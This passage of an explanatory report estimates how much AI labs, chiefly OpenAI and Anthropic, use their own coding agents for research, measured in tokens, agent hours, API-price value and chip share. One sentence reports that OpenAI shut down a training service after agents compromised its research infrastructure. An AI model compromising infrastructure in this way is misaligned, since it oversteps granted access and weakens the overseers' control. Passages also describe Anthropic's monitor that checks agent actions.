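# How much AI labs use their own models for research, and what is lost by not counting it

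## What internal AI use is and how it can be counted

Internal AI use means an AI lab's staff running AI models, usually the lab's own, for the lab's coding and research. Engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have AI systems write and test code, monitor training runs, analyse results and look for faults. This takes computing power and does work that people used to do, so it is an input to research, like salaries and chips. Economists and forecasters who study why AI improves have estimates of the labs' chips and spending, but nothing comparable for internal use.

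One incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the work involved. A routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic estimates that this took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. The company also chose the example.

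Those two hours would not show up in public data. Anthropic's headcount stayed the same, and Claude ran on chips already included in estimates of the lab's total, such as the one in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, started from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and estimated somewhat over a million top-end chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025. That number covers both research and serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, but these totals don't separate research from customer use either.

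The data include the chips that Claude used, but without a label. They don't include Claude's labour, except through the engineer, who now seems to work much faster. Anthropic says that doing the work now takes almost no human time, though it still takes compute.

### What an agent consumes

Language models read and write tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Every answer to a customer is inference, and so is every step a coding agent takes. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out a task over many steps.

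Those steps form a loop. The model reads its instructions and writes a command, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model then rereads the whole text, including the result, and writes the next command. *The AI factory stack*, an essay by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, attributes companies' surprise at their first bills for agents to this rereading. Agents also start subagents, which explore, retry and report back, running loops of their own.

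In an invented example, an agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of twenty steps adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500. The model rereads all the earlier text at each step, so by the end it has written 10,000 tokens and read 580,000, although its input was never longer than 48,000. Providers can store text that the model has already processed, so they charge less for reading it again, and their price lists have separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens.

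Research compute is the computing power that a lab spends on experiments, data generation and training. The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a small part of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that final runs took 9.6% of this. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and models that the companies never released. If a lab books its agents' inference as research, that spending is included in the remainder and not shown separately.

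### Four units

Tokens are the easiest thing to count because a lab can log them automatically. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model and may be worth more. In the example above, the total is 590,000 tokens if the lab includes what the model read and 10,000 if it doesn't. Agents that kept longer histories would raise the count without getting any more done.

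Measuring use in money partly solves this, because prices weight the different kinds of token. The usual figure is the API-price value, which is what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens at list prices (the API is the interface through which developers buy access to a model). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it to describe how much the company's researchers consume. List prices include the seller's margin and change when the seller changes them, so the figure is not the lab's cost. It may not be a good guide to value either. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mentions that OpenAI sets no quantity limits on its staff's use of AI. Its researchers therefore never have to decide whether a day of tokens is worth $600, as a customer who pays that much presumably has.

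Agent hours are useful because they can be compared with human hours. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, summed over all the agents that run at once. What counts as running time is a matter of convention. Johnston and colleagues add up the time the agent takes over each request, including gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses. They drop longer gaps because the agent is then probably waiting for its user. They add overlapping runs together, so one employee can accumulate more than 24 agent hours in a day. They exclude runs started by a batch script, which probably matters more at an AI lab than elsewhere, since starting agents by script is one obvious way to automate research on a large scale.

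Under this convention, an agent that waits twenty minutes for a test to finish adds as much as one that writes code for twenty minutes, and a model that does the same job twice as fast adds half as much. When OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in its research organisation, Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) wrongly described this running time as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more accurately describes the number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

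Chip time is the hardest of the four for an outsider to get, but it is the only one that puts internal use on the same scale as training and customer service, so it is needed to work out what share of a lab's computing power goes to its own agents. The basic unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. This conversion ignores how busy the chips are, and Denain and Wu warn that chips are less busy during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Chip time also falls when engineers find a more efficient way to run the same model, even if the agents do as much as before.

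Converting between the units is risky, as another Anthropic project shows. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That is 100 agent-workdays against perhaps ten human ones, and the compute cost $22.50 per agent-hour, less than a research engineer earns. Neither figure reflects that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, or that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also does not say how much of the $18,000 paid for the agents' own inference and how much for the experiments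 they ran.

### Where the boundary runs

An experiment counts as research compute whether a person or an agent launches it. The agent's reading and writing while planning, launching and interpreting the experiment counts as internal AI use. If an agent writes a script that has a model generate a million training examples, writing the script is internal use and generating the examples is research compute.

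*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing work in GPU-hours under four headings (research and development, external inference, internal inference and monitoring) and publish regular summaries that an auditor can check. The log entries for agents and the research jobs they launched would point to each other. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D and about 12% of its compute for "AI-driven AI R&D", so the company must already have some rule for distinguishing the two categories.

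Internal use includes staff running agents on the lab's code and experiments, but not serving customers. Cases where a model runs as part of training are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Each attempt, or rollout, is mechanically inference. Labs also use inference to generate synthetic data and to run automated evaluations, which put a new model through a set of tests.

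Dean and Larsen count rollouts and evaluations as internal inference, along with coding agents. They want to verify that a company has slowed down, so any compute that makes models more capable is relevant. A study of how much AI helps researchers needs a narrower definition that excludes rollouts, synthetic data and evaluations. Analysts usually count these as research compute already, so counting them as assistance too would count the same chips twice. It would also make a lab that switched to a training method with more rollouts appear to rely more on AI help. Dean and Larsen concede that there are many edge cases and that a crisp definition is hard to give. Their sample disclosure has no separate category for internal inference.

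The figures that labs publish don't always follow the narrow definition either. Johnston and colleagues' data on OpenAI workers include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, whose use is internal but isn't research. OpenAI's figures for "researchers" cover everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action by an agent before it takes effect. No researcher asked for that inference, but it would not happen without the agents, so it is reasonable to count it as an overhead of internal use, as long as this is stated.

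Staff may also use another company's model. The work then helps the buyer's research, but the chips are serving the seller's customers, so whether this counts as a lab's internal use depends on whether one is counting help or chips. For a study of research inputs, it makes sense to count the use for the buyer, although the buyer's own logs may miss it. It can also be unclear which chips belong in a lab's total. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and that whether it includes those chips may change its estimates by 10 to 25%.

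### Attribution

Attribution divides the growth in AI capability among its causes. An analyst measures how much the models improved, estimates how much of the improvement came from additional computing power and how much from additional researchers, and calls the rest the residual. People often interpret the residual as the contribution of better ideas. As a hypothetical example, if capability rose by ten points in a year, with five from extra chips and two from extra staff, the residual would be three points.

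If agents did a good part of that year's engineering, the calculation has no separate term for their contribution, so it gets counted as something else. If the analyst estimated the effect of staff from headcount, the extra work each person got done goes into the residual and looks like the result of good ideas. If the use of agents grew in step with the number of chips, the analyst may credit their contribution to chips, as though the lab had run bigger experiments. OpenAI's data have this problem. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. The mistake matters for forecasts because a lab can add agents as fast as it can find chips to run them, but it can't add good ideas or good researchers that way.

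Giving outsiders access to internal data helps, up to a point. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the conclusion for themselves. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had described the public evidence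 as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Ideally, that evidence would show the size of the input, how fast it is growing and how much each unit is worth. Logs can be used to measure the first two, if a lab keeps the same unit and the same boundary on what it counts. The worth of a unit is much harder to measure, and the logs would be the same whatever it was. For example, OpenAI has 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human one, the agents add 31% to the lab's research labour. If it is worth half, they add 155%.

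## Usage logs: tokens, agent hours and spending inside the labs

Outsiders can see some of what OpenAI's engineers produce, and Epoch AI has studied their work in Codex's public code repository, but only OpenAI can count the agents and tokens used to produce it. The company has published two sets of such counts. In June 2026 Johnston and colleagues analysed the Codex logs of its whole staff, up to 11 June. In September OpenAI released figures for its research organisation alone, up to August. Both sets are self-reported, and everyone who wrote the June paper worked for OpenAI, two of them as academics on contract.

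### Codex use across OpenAI

Johnston and colleagues compared individual users with personal accounts, organisational users with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. They mainly wanted to describe how agents spread through the economy. They treated OpenAI as an unusually favourable case because its staff know the models well, management wants them to use agents, and extra use costs them little or nothing. The comparison is also useful for studying internal use because the same company logged the same tool for all three groups.

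The researchers took token counts and running times from the logs and used automated classifiers to sort requests by type of work, without reading people's messages. They checked one classifier, which labels a user as a developer or another kind of worker, against the job titles of a small sample of employees. It labelled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. They used OpenAI's staff records to compare its departments.

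The paper also reports that 25.6% of users in May 2026 made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. This figure describes the public rather than OpenAI's staff, because it comes from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had let OpenAI train on their data.

By 11 June, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for organisational users and 16.5% for individual users. A worker could still use ChatGPT every day and barely affect the total, because a chat answer may run to a few hundred tokens, while an agent can write code, commands and notes for hours.

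Heavy users dominate the total too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the paper, puts Codex's share at more than 85% for the average worker, well below its 99.8% share of the total. For example, if one employee generates 1,000 tokens, half of them in Codex, and another generates 999,000, all in Codex, the average of their shares is 75%, but Codex has produced 99.95% of the tokens. Johnston and colleagues found a much wider gap among engineers at customer organisations, where Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's.

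Growth was fastest in research. The median researcher at OpenAI generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 32 times in customer support, 27 in engineering and 13 in the legal department. Each figure covers the preceding 28 days and only people who were active in that time. The figures exclude the tokens the models read, so if the agents' working histories grew longer over the same months, the median researcher's total token use rose by more than 56 times.

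Part of the increase came from workers switching from chatbots to Codex, an agent. Until August 2025, the average OpenAI worker used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens. Engineers had moved most of their use to it by about the end of the year. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, then to about 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions and asking teams for feedback. Switching to an agent multiplies a person's token use, but each person can switch only once. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth to both the switch and more intensive use afterwards, but don't estimate how much each contributed. Extrapolating the 56-fold rise therefore projects a one-time change into the future along with whatever growth will continue.

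The typical employee's use looks more modest when measured by running time. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how many agents people ran at once, counting agents in separate threads as simultaneous if their work overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more running at some point, and 10.7% never had more than one. About two-thirds of outside users never ran two together. These figures are peaks, so an engineer who ran five agents for a few minutes counts the same as one who kept five going all week. Running time matters more for estimating how much agents contribute.

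### The research organisation in August

OpenAI's September figures cover a smaller group and are much larger. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. OpenAI doesn't bill its researchers, so "spending" is a common but loose term for this usage.

With a spread that wide, multiplying the median by the number of staff would give a total more than a third too low. If the top tenth of the organisation use at least $7,000 each a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 even if the lower half use nothing.

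The organisation's mid-August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday works out to 24.8 agent hours for each day a person works, about ten times the June paper's 2.5-hour median. The two figures don't conflict, because they describe different quantities, people and months.

The 2.5 hours is the median across employees, whereas the 3.1 is the running time of all the agents divided by the working time of all the people. A few heavy users can raise that average without affecting the median. Suppose ten people run agents for 1, 1, 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 6, 12, 25 and 70 hours. The median is 2.5 hours, but the total is 124 hours, or 1.55 agent-workdays per person. The June median also includes departments outside research, which were using agents less.

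OpenAI states that until June, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, so the ratio of agent hours to human hours was below 1. If it was near 1 when Johnston and colleagues took their measurement, the average researcher had about eight agent hours per workday, roughly three times the company-wide median. A few heavy users and differences between departments could easily account for that. The remaining factor of three is growth between June and August.

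The counting methods may also differ. Johnston and colleagues left out agents started by a batch script, while OpenAI published the 3.1 figure without defining running time. The September post defines its measure of simultaneous agents as the share of researchers whose daily peak, including subagents, reaches a threshold such as four. The June paper used weekly peaks and did not mention subagents, so the 28.6% can't be combined with OpenAI's later figures to show a trend.

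The total is the better of the two figures for estimating research labour, because a lab's output depends on all of its agents, not just the typical employee's. But the total depends heavily on the people with the most agents, and their last agent hour is probably worth less than their first, because someone with 71 hours of agent work to review each day can't check much of it closely.

OpenAI says its counts cover most but not all use of coding agents, because its researchers' tools keep changing. The gaps affect measured growth as well as the total. If the company gradually connected more tools to its logs, some of the apparent increase comes from better record-keeping. If researchers moved to new tools before the company logged them, the true increase was larger than the measured one. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and doesn't estimate how much use is missing.

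### What the tokens were for

OpenAI also sorted the research organisation's agent tokens by kind of work, using a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET, which economists use to study automation, is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy and the tasks in each. It is too coarse for AI research. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed for that job, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, would cover nearly everything such a researcher does.

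Denain, Kwon and Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI proposal, broke the work into over sixty tasks under six headings:

- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing research ideas and engineering plans
- building code and datasets
- running training, evaluations, hardware and the serving of models
- analysing experiments, models and outside work
- communicating findings and decisions

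Each heading has subdivisions. Running, for example, includes separate ones for monitoring training runs for problems, keeping clusters of chips healthy and keeping the service to customers reliable. Denain and colleagues also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI now automates it. OpenAI used only the headings and tasks, but Anthropic has since built a measure on the ratings.

Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output tokens.

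Some evidence besides token counts also supports the growth in technical help. OpenAI found that posts had declined in one of the main internal channels where its researchers ask other teams for help. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have replaced at least some human help. You can't tell this from token counts alone, because researchers may also ask agents questions they would never have taken to a colleague.

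The small share for planning is harder to interpret. Choosing between two experiments may take a few paragraphs, while monitoring a training run over a weekend can mean writing a note every few minutes. Planning's share would be tiny if agents had no part in it, and probably also if researchers consulted an agent before every decision. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, which fits the first explanation, but the token shares can't confirm it.

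Denain and colleagues call their list a first attempt, drawn from earlier literature and brainstorming, and they want its categories to overlap less. For example, when an agent rewrites code to fix a crashed training run, a classifier has to choose between building and running. They also warn that the list reflects how people do research now. Agents might not need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can pass results to each other another way. A fall in communication tokens could then mean that agents were doing more of the research, with fewer people to inform.

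### How fast use is growing

In an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson estimated that OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month, "according to breakpoint fits". A breakpoint fit is a way of handling a series whose growth rate changes. The analyst takes the logarithm of spending, so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, and then allows the line to bend. In the simplest version, with s(t) for spending in month t and τ for the date of the bend:

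log₂ s(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here a is the starting level. Spending doubles b times a month before τ and b + c times a month afterwards, so if it doubles monthly after τ, b + c is about 1. A computer tries many dates for τ and keeps the one that leaves the smallest errors. The model can also have several bends, in which case the current growth rate is the slope of the last piece.

If the last piece is short, a single event can determine its slope. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, described OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily spending. Spending stayed near zero through February and rose to about $50 by April and $150 by June. It stayed between $150 and $165 into July, then climbed to about $600 in late August.

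On these rough readings, spending doubled about every 40 days between April and late August, and at about the same rate from June. From late July, when the steep climb began, it doubled in under three weeks. Epoch AI's estimate of a month falls in between, so the estimated doubling time depends heavily on where the last segment of the trend begins.

There is some evidence that the underlying growth was steady, though. Extending the growth from April to early June would have predicted about $330 by mid-July, twice the real figure, and about $630 by 20 August, close to the real figure. The pause in early summer and the rush after it may have been temporary departures from a fairly constant trend. Other figures from OpenAI suggest similar growth rates, except at the very top of the distribution. The doubling times in this table are calculated from the published growth, assuming steady growth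 within each period.

| Measure | Period in 2025–26 | Growth | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, median researcher | November to June | 56-fold | about 38 days | OpenAI |
| Agent hours, 99th percentile of all staff | 7 April to 11 June | 1.9-fold | about 71 days | Johnston and colleagues |
| Agent time per human workday, research organisation | start of June to mid-August | more than 3.1-fold | 46 days or less | OpenAI |
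| API-price value, median researcher | April to late August | about 12-fold | about 40 days | Willison, from OpenAI's chart |

Johnston and colleagues found that agent hours grew proportionally faster among lighter users than among heavy users, perhaps because heavy users already had agents running day and night. This suggests that the median overstates growth in total hours, since much of its rise comes from ordinary researchers catching up with early adopters. The ratio of agent time to human time is the closest of the four measures to a total, and it doubled at least every 46 days over the summer. The evidence for spring and summer as a whole therefore better supports a doubling every five to seven weeks than every month, although a month may be right for the most recent weeks.

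Neither rate can last long. If spending doubled every month, the median researcher's $600 a day would become about $2.5 million a day after a year, an increase of more than 4,000-fold. Elsewhere in *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. A lab can make up the difference for a while by taking chips from other work. But if agents used 1% of a lab's chips, they would need more than all of them after seven doublings at constant efficiency.

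Willison's best guess is that the late-July jump happened because employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's post doesn't explain the jump. If he is right, some of the rise could come from the new model's higher list price, which would raise the API-price value even if staff used the same number of tokens. The steep part of the curve would also be a response to one release, and it might flatten again, as the earlier rise did in June.

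The timing also fits other explanations. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tight restrictions, and teams had to reconfigure their workflows. They may well have given a lot of that work to agents. On 7 August OpenAI began to require staff to run Astra in higher-security research environments, which may have made the model less convenient as an everyday assistant. Yet about a week later, median spending was above $600. This is only weak evidence against Willison's guess, because researchers could have kept using Astra inside those environments. A breakdown of spending by model would probably settle the question.

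### Anthropic's agents and Meta's leaderboard

In a blog post of 17 September 2026, Anthropic used a different unit, reporting that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. The number also appears in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, and in Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which gives it as "over 30,000". According to Mint, it covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most, so the company-wide number is presumably higher.

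If 30,000 agents is an average over 24 hours, it comes to 720,000 agent hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. Anthropic would need about 29,000 people in research and engineering to have the same ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays as OpenAI's research organisation. If it had 3,000, a round number used for illustration, the ratio would be 30 to 1, about ten times OpenAI's.

A real difference of that size between two such similar companies seems unlikely, and it is more likely that they count differently. The 30,000 figure might describe busy hours rather than the average hour. It might also include agents that other software started, or agents that were open but idle.

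According to the same post, Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents ran all month, they would total about 22 million agent hours, so each would have made roughly 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. A coding agent that is reading files and running short commands can act several times a minute, so many of the 30,000 may have been waiting at any given moment for a test, an experiment or a person. This is only suggestive, because "more than a billion" has no upper limit and some single steps take a long time. Still, a lab that published both the number of open agents and the number of actions would let outsiders work out how busy its agents were, which they can't do from either number alone.

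In April 2026 Meta introduced a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracks token consumption by team, according to The Next Web. The name suggests that at least some of the tokens came from Anthropic's Claude models.

The leaderboard also gives staff a reason to use more tokens, whether or not the work needs them. Teams that want to rank higher can let agents run longer, give them more to read or start several on the same problem, which would look like rapid adoption in the logs. OpenAI doesn't limit how many tokens its staff use, and it publishes how much they use, so a weaker form of the same pressure may exist there. The Next Web criticizes both Meta's leaderboard and OpenAI's June paper for measuring the volume of input and not the value of the output.

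## Company accounts and prices: how much compute internal use takes

OpenAI's figure of $600 a day for its median researcher is what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens. OpenAI itself pays for chips, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many chips its staff's agents use. Outsiders can estimate the number from prices, profit margins and company accounts. For OpenAI in August 2026, the estimates range from about 0.1% to about 10% of its chips, depending on assumptions that nobody outside the company can check.

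### From list price to cost

A list price includes the seller's margin, and margins at AI labs have changed a lot in a short time. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 40%, meaning that the company spent 60 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, provided better figures in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.29 billion. That left 85 cents of each dollar, compared with 12 cents a year earlier.

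Usage worth a dollar at API prices might therefore cost a lab 60 cents or 15 cents. Even 15 cents could be too high, because subscribers and large customers often pay less per token than the list price, so the cost is a smaller share of the list price than of revenue. But staff may use large unreleased models that cost more to run and have no list price.

Agents also use an unusual mix of tokens. The invented agent described earlier read 580,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 over twenty steps. Only 48,000 of the tokens it read were new, and it reread the other 532,000 from a cache. Suppose the provider charges $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. These prices are also invented, but a discount of about 90% on cached input is common. The run would cost 76 cents. Cached input makes up 90% of the tokens but only 27 cents of the bill. Without the discount,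 the run would cost $3.15.

A real bill seems to show the same pattern. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026, posted a screenshot of 30 days of API charges totaling $1,305,088.81. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, he was running about 100 Codex agents, which used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. An agent rarely writes more than a few thousand tokens per request, so nearly all of these must have been input, and the agents had probably read most of it in earlier requests.

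Steinberger had also switched on Fast Mode, which costs more and gives quicker answers. He estimated that the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it, or 50 cents per million tokens. Multiplying his 603 billion tokens by the $5 price for new input would give $3 million, ten times too much.

It isn't clear how closely the discount for cached text matches what the lab saves. Rereading cached text takes memory but much less calculation. If a provider charges more for it than it costs, agent use is more profitable than other use, and an estimate based on the average margin overstates the cost of internal use.

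Besides paying for the chips it uses internally, a lab that is short of chips gives up their other uses. Anthropic states in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving them brought in $6.84. If staff agents take chips that would have served paying customers, Anthropic still pays for the chips and also loses the sales. The value of this internal use at API prices, minus commissions to cloud partners, is then a fairly good measure of the loss, even though it is several times the cost in the accounts.

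If the agents displace experiments, the loss doesn't appear in any price. OpenAI has released some data on how quickly research chips are reassigned. When it restricted its Astra model to high-security environments on 7 August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI says this fits researchers' reports that they found other uses for the compute. So if an agent weren't using its chips, another researcher probably would, and running the agent displaces that researcher's experiment.

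This pressure is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that global demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### An estimate in chips

The figures OpenAI published put average use in its research organisation at $940 or more per person per day. OpenAI doesn't give the organisation's headcount, so it is easiest to work out the chips for every 1,000 people:

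1. At $940 each, 1,000 people use $940,000 of tokens a day at API prices.
2. With a 40% margin, those tokens cost OpenAI $564,000.
3. At $2 for an hour of one H100-equivalent, that pays for 282,000 chip-hours a day.
4. Spread over 24 hours, this is 11,750 H100-equivalents running all the time.

As a formula, with N people, average daily use s, margin m and hourly chip price p:

chips = N × s × (1 − m) / (24 × p)

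The 40% margin is Anthropic's for 2025, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparable one. The $2 hourly price is close to the median of $1.95 Epoch AI used for Anthropic's chips in 2024, and within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed. It also roughly matches OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and estimates that its chips grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million over the year. If the growth was smooth, OpenAI had about 900,000 chips on average, which works out to $2.07 an hour for each.

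Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At the median, agents for 1,000 researchers would take 0.7% of the company's chips. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers, so the agents would take about 1.3% of the research half.

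This compares agents in August with chips from the previous December, so it overstates the share. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is $137 million a day, and $564,000 is 0.4% of it. This calculation doesn't need a chip price, but it assumes OpenAI spends as planned.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the December chip estimate for comparison.

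| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Share of 1.74 million |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 1,000 people, $940 a day, 40% margin, $2 an hour | 11,750 | 0.7% |
| Margin of 85% | 2,940 | 0.2% |
| Chip price of $3.00 an hour | 7,830 | 0.4% |
| Chip price of $1.50 an hour | 15,670 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 people | 35,250 | 2.0% |
| Average use of $3,770 a day | 47,100 | 2.7% |

The last row is a guess at the true average, unlike the lower bound, which counts nothing for the lower half of the organisation. It assumes a lognormal distribution, which is probably more realistic and is often used for quantities such as income, where a few values are very high. With a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000, this distribution has an average of about $3,770, four times the lower bound. Most of the difference comes from people above the 90th percentile, whose use OpenAI hasn't described.

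The assumptions that give the most chips (3,000 people, $3,770 of use per person per day, a 40% margin and $1.50 per chip-hour) produce 188,500 H100-equivalents, or 11% of the December total. Those that give the fewest produce about 2,000, or 0.1%. The chip price matters least. The other three assumptions each change the answer by a factor of three or four, and OpenAI could settle them by publishing the headcount, the average use per person and the margin.

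### What an agent hour costs

Dividing the same $940 by the research organisation's 24.8 agent hours per person per working day gives at least $38 per agent hour at API prices. Steinberger's bill provides a separate check. A hundred agents running for 30 days make 72,000 agent hours, so his bill works out to about $18 per agent hour, or about $4 without Fast Mode.

| Estimate | API-price value per agent hour |
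|---|---|
| Steinberger, without Fast Mode | about $4 |
| Steinberger, as billed | about $18 |
| OpenAI's research organisation, lower bound | $38 |
| OpenAI's research organisation, if average use is $3,770 | $152 |

Several things could explain why the figure for OpenAI's researchers is higher. The count of 100 agents is approximate, and if only half were working at any moment, Steinberger's figure would double to $36. He mainly used GPT-5.5, and by August some researchers may have had a larger and more expensive model. OpenAI may also have left some subagents out of the running time while counting their tokens in the dollar figure.

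The $152 figure is harder to explain. It is 36 times Steinberger's cost without Fast Mode, for agents that do broadly similar work, and would require unusually expensive models or a great deal of unrecorded running time. So the lognormal average is probably too high, and the true average may be closer to $940 than to $3,770, although this depends on how well one engineer's open-source project represents AI research.

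The agent hour also gives a rough check on the margin. At a 40% margin, a $38 agent hour costs $23 to run, which pays for more than eleven H100-equivalents for the whole hour. That seems like a lot for one agent, since providers run many users' requests together on the same chips and an agent spends some of its time waiting for tests and commands. At an 85% margin, the same hour takes about three H100-equivalents, and an hour at Steinberger's price without Fast Mode takes about a third of one. This supports a margin nearer to Anthropic's recent 85% than to 40%, and so the lower chip estimates in the earlier table.

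Steinberger's bill shows how loosely price and cost can be related when a lab is its own customer. The API bill was $1.3 million, but OpenAI covered it, so the company paid only for the chips and electricity. It is also a borderline case of internal use. Steinberger is on OpenAI's staff and OpenAI treats the spending as a research investment, but his agents were fixing bugs and reviewing code for an open-source project that he said would move to an independent foundation. If OpenAI included him in its research organisation's figures, he alone would add about $43,500 a day to the total, which would raise the daily average in an organisation of 1,000 people by about $43 per person.

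### Where the accounts put internal inference

Anthropic's accounts have no separate line for internal use of its models. Its main costs fall into three categories. Cost of revenue is what it spends on running Claude for customers. Sales and marketing includes the commissions it pays to cloud partners. Research and development (R&D) covers training, experiments and, according to Tom's Hardware, any internal use.

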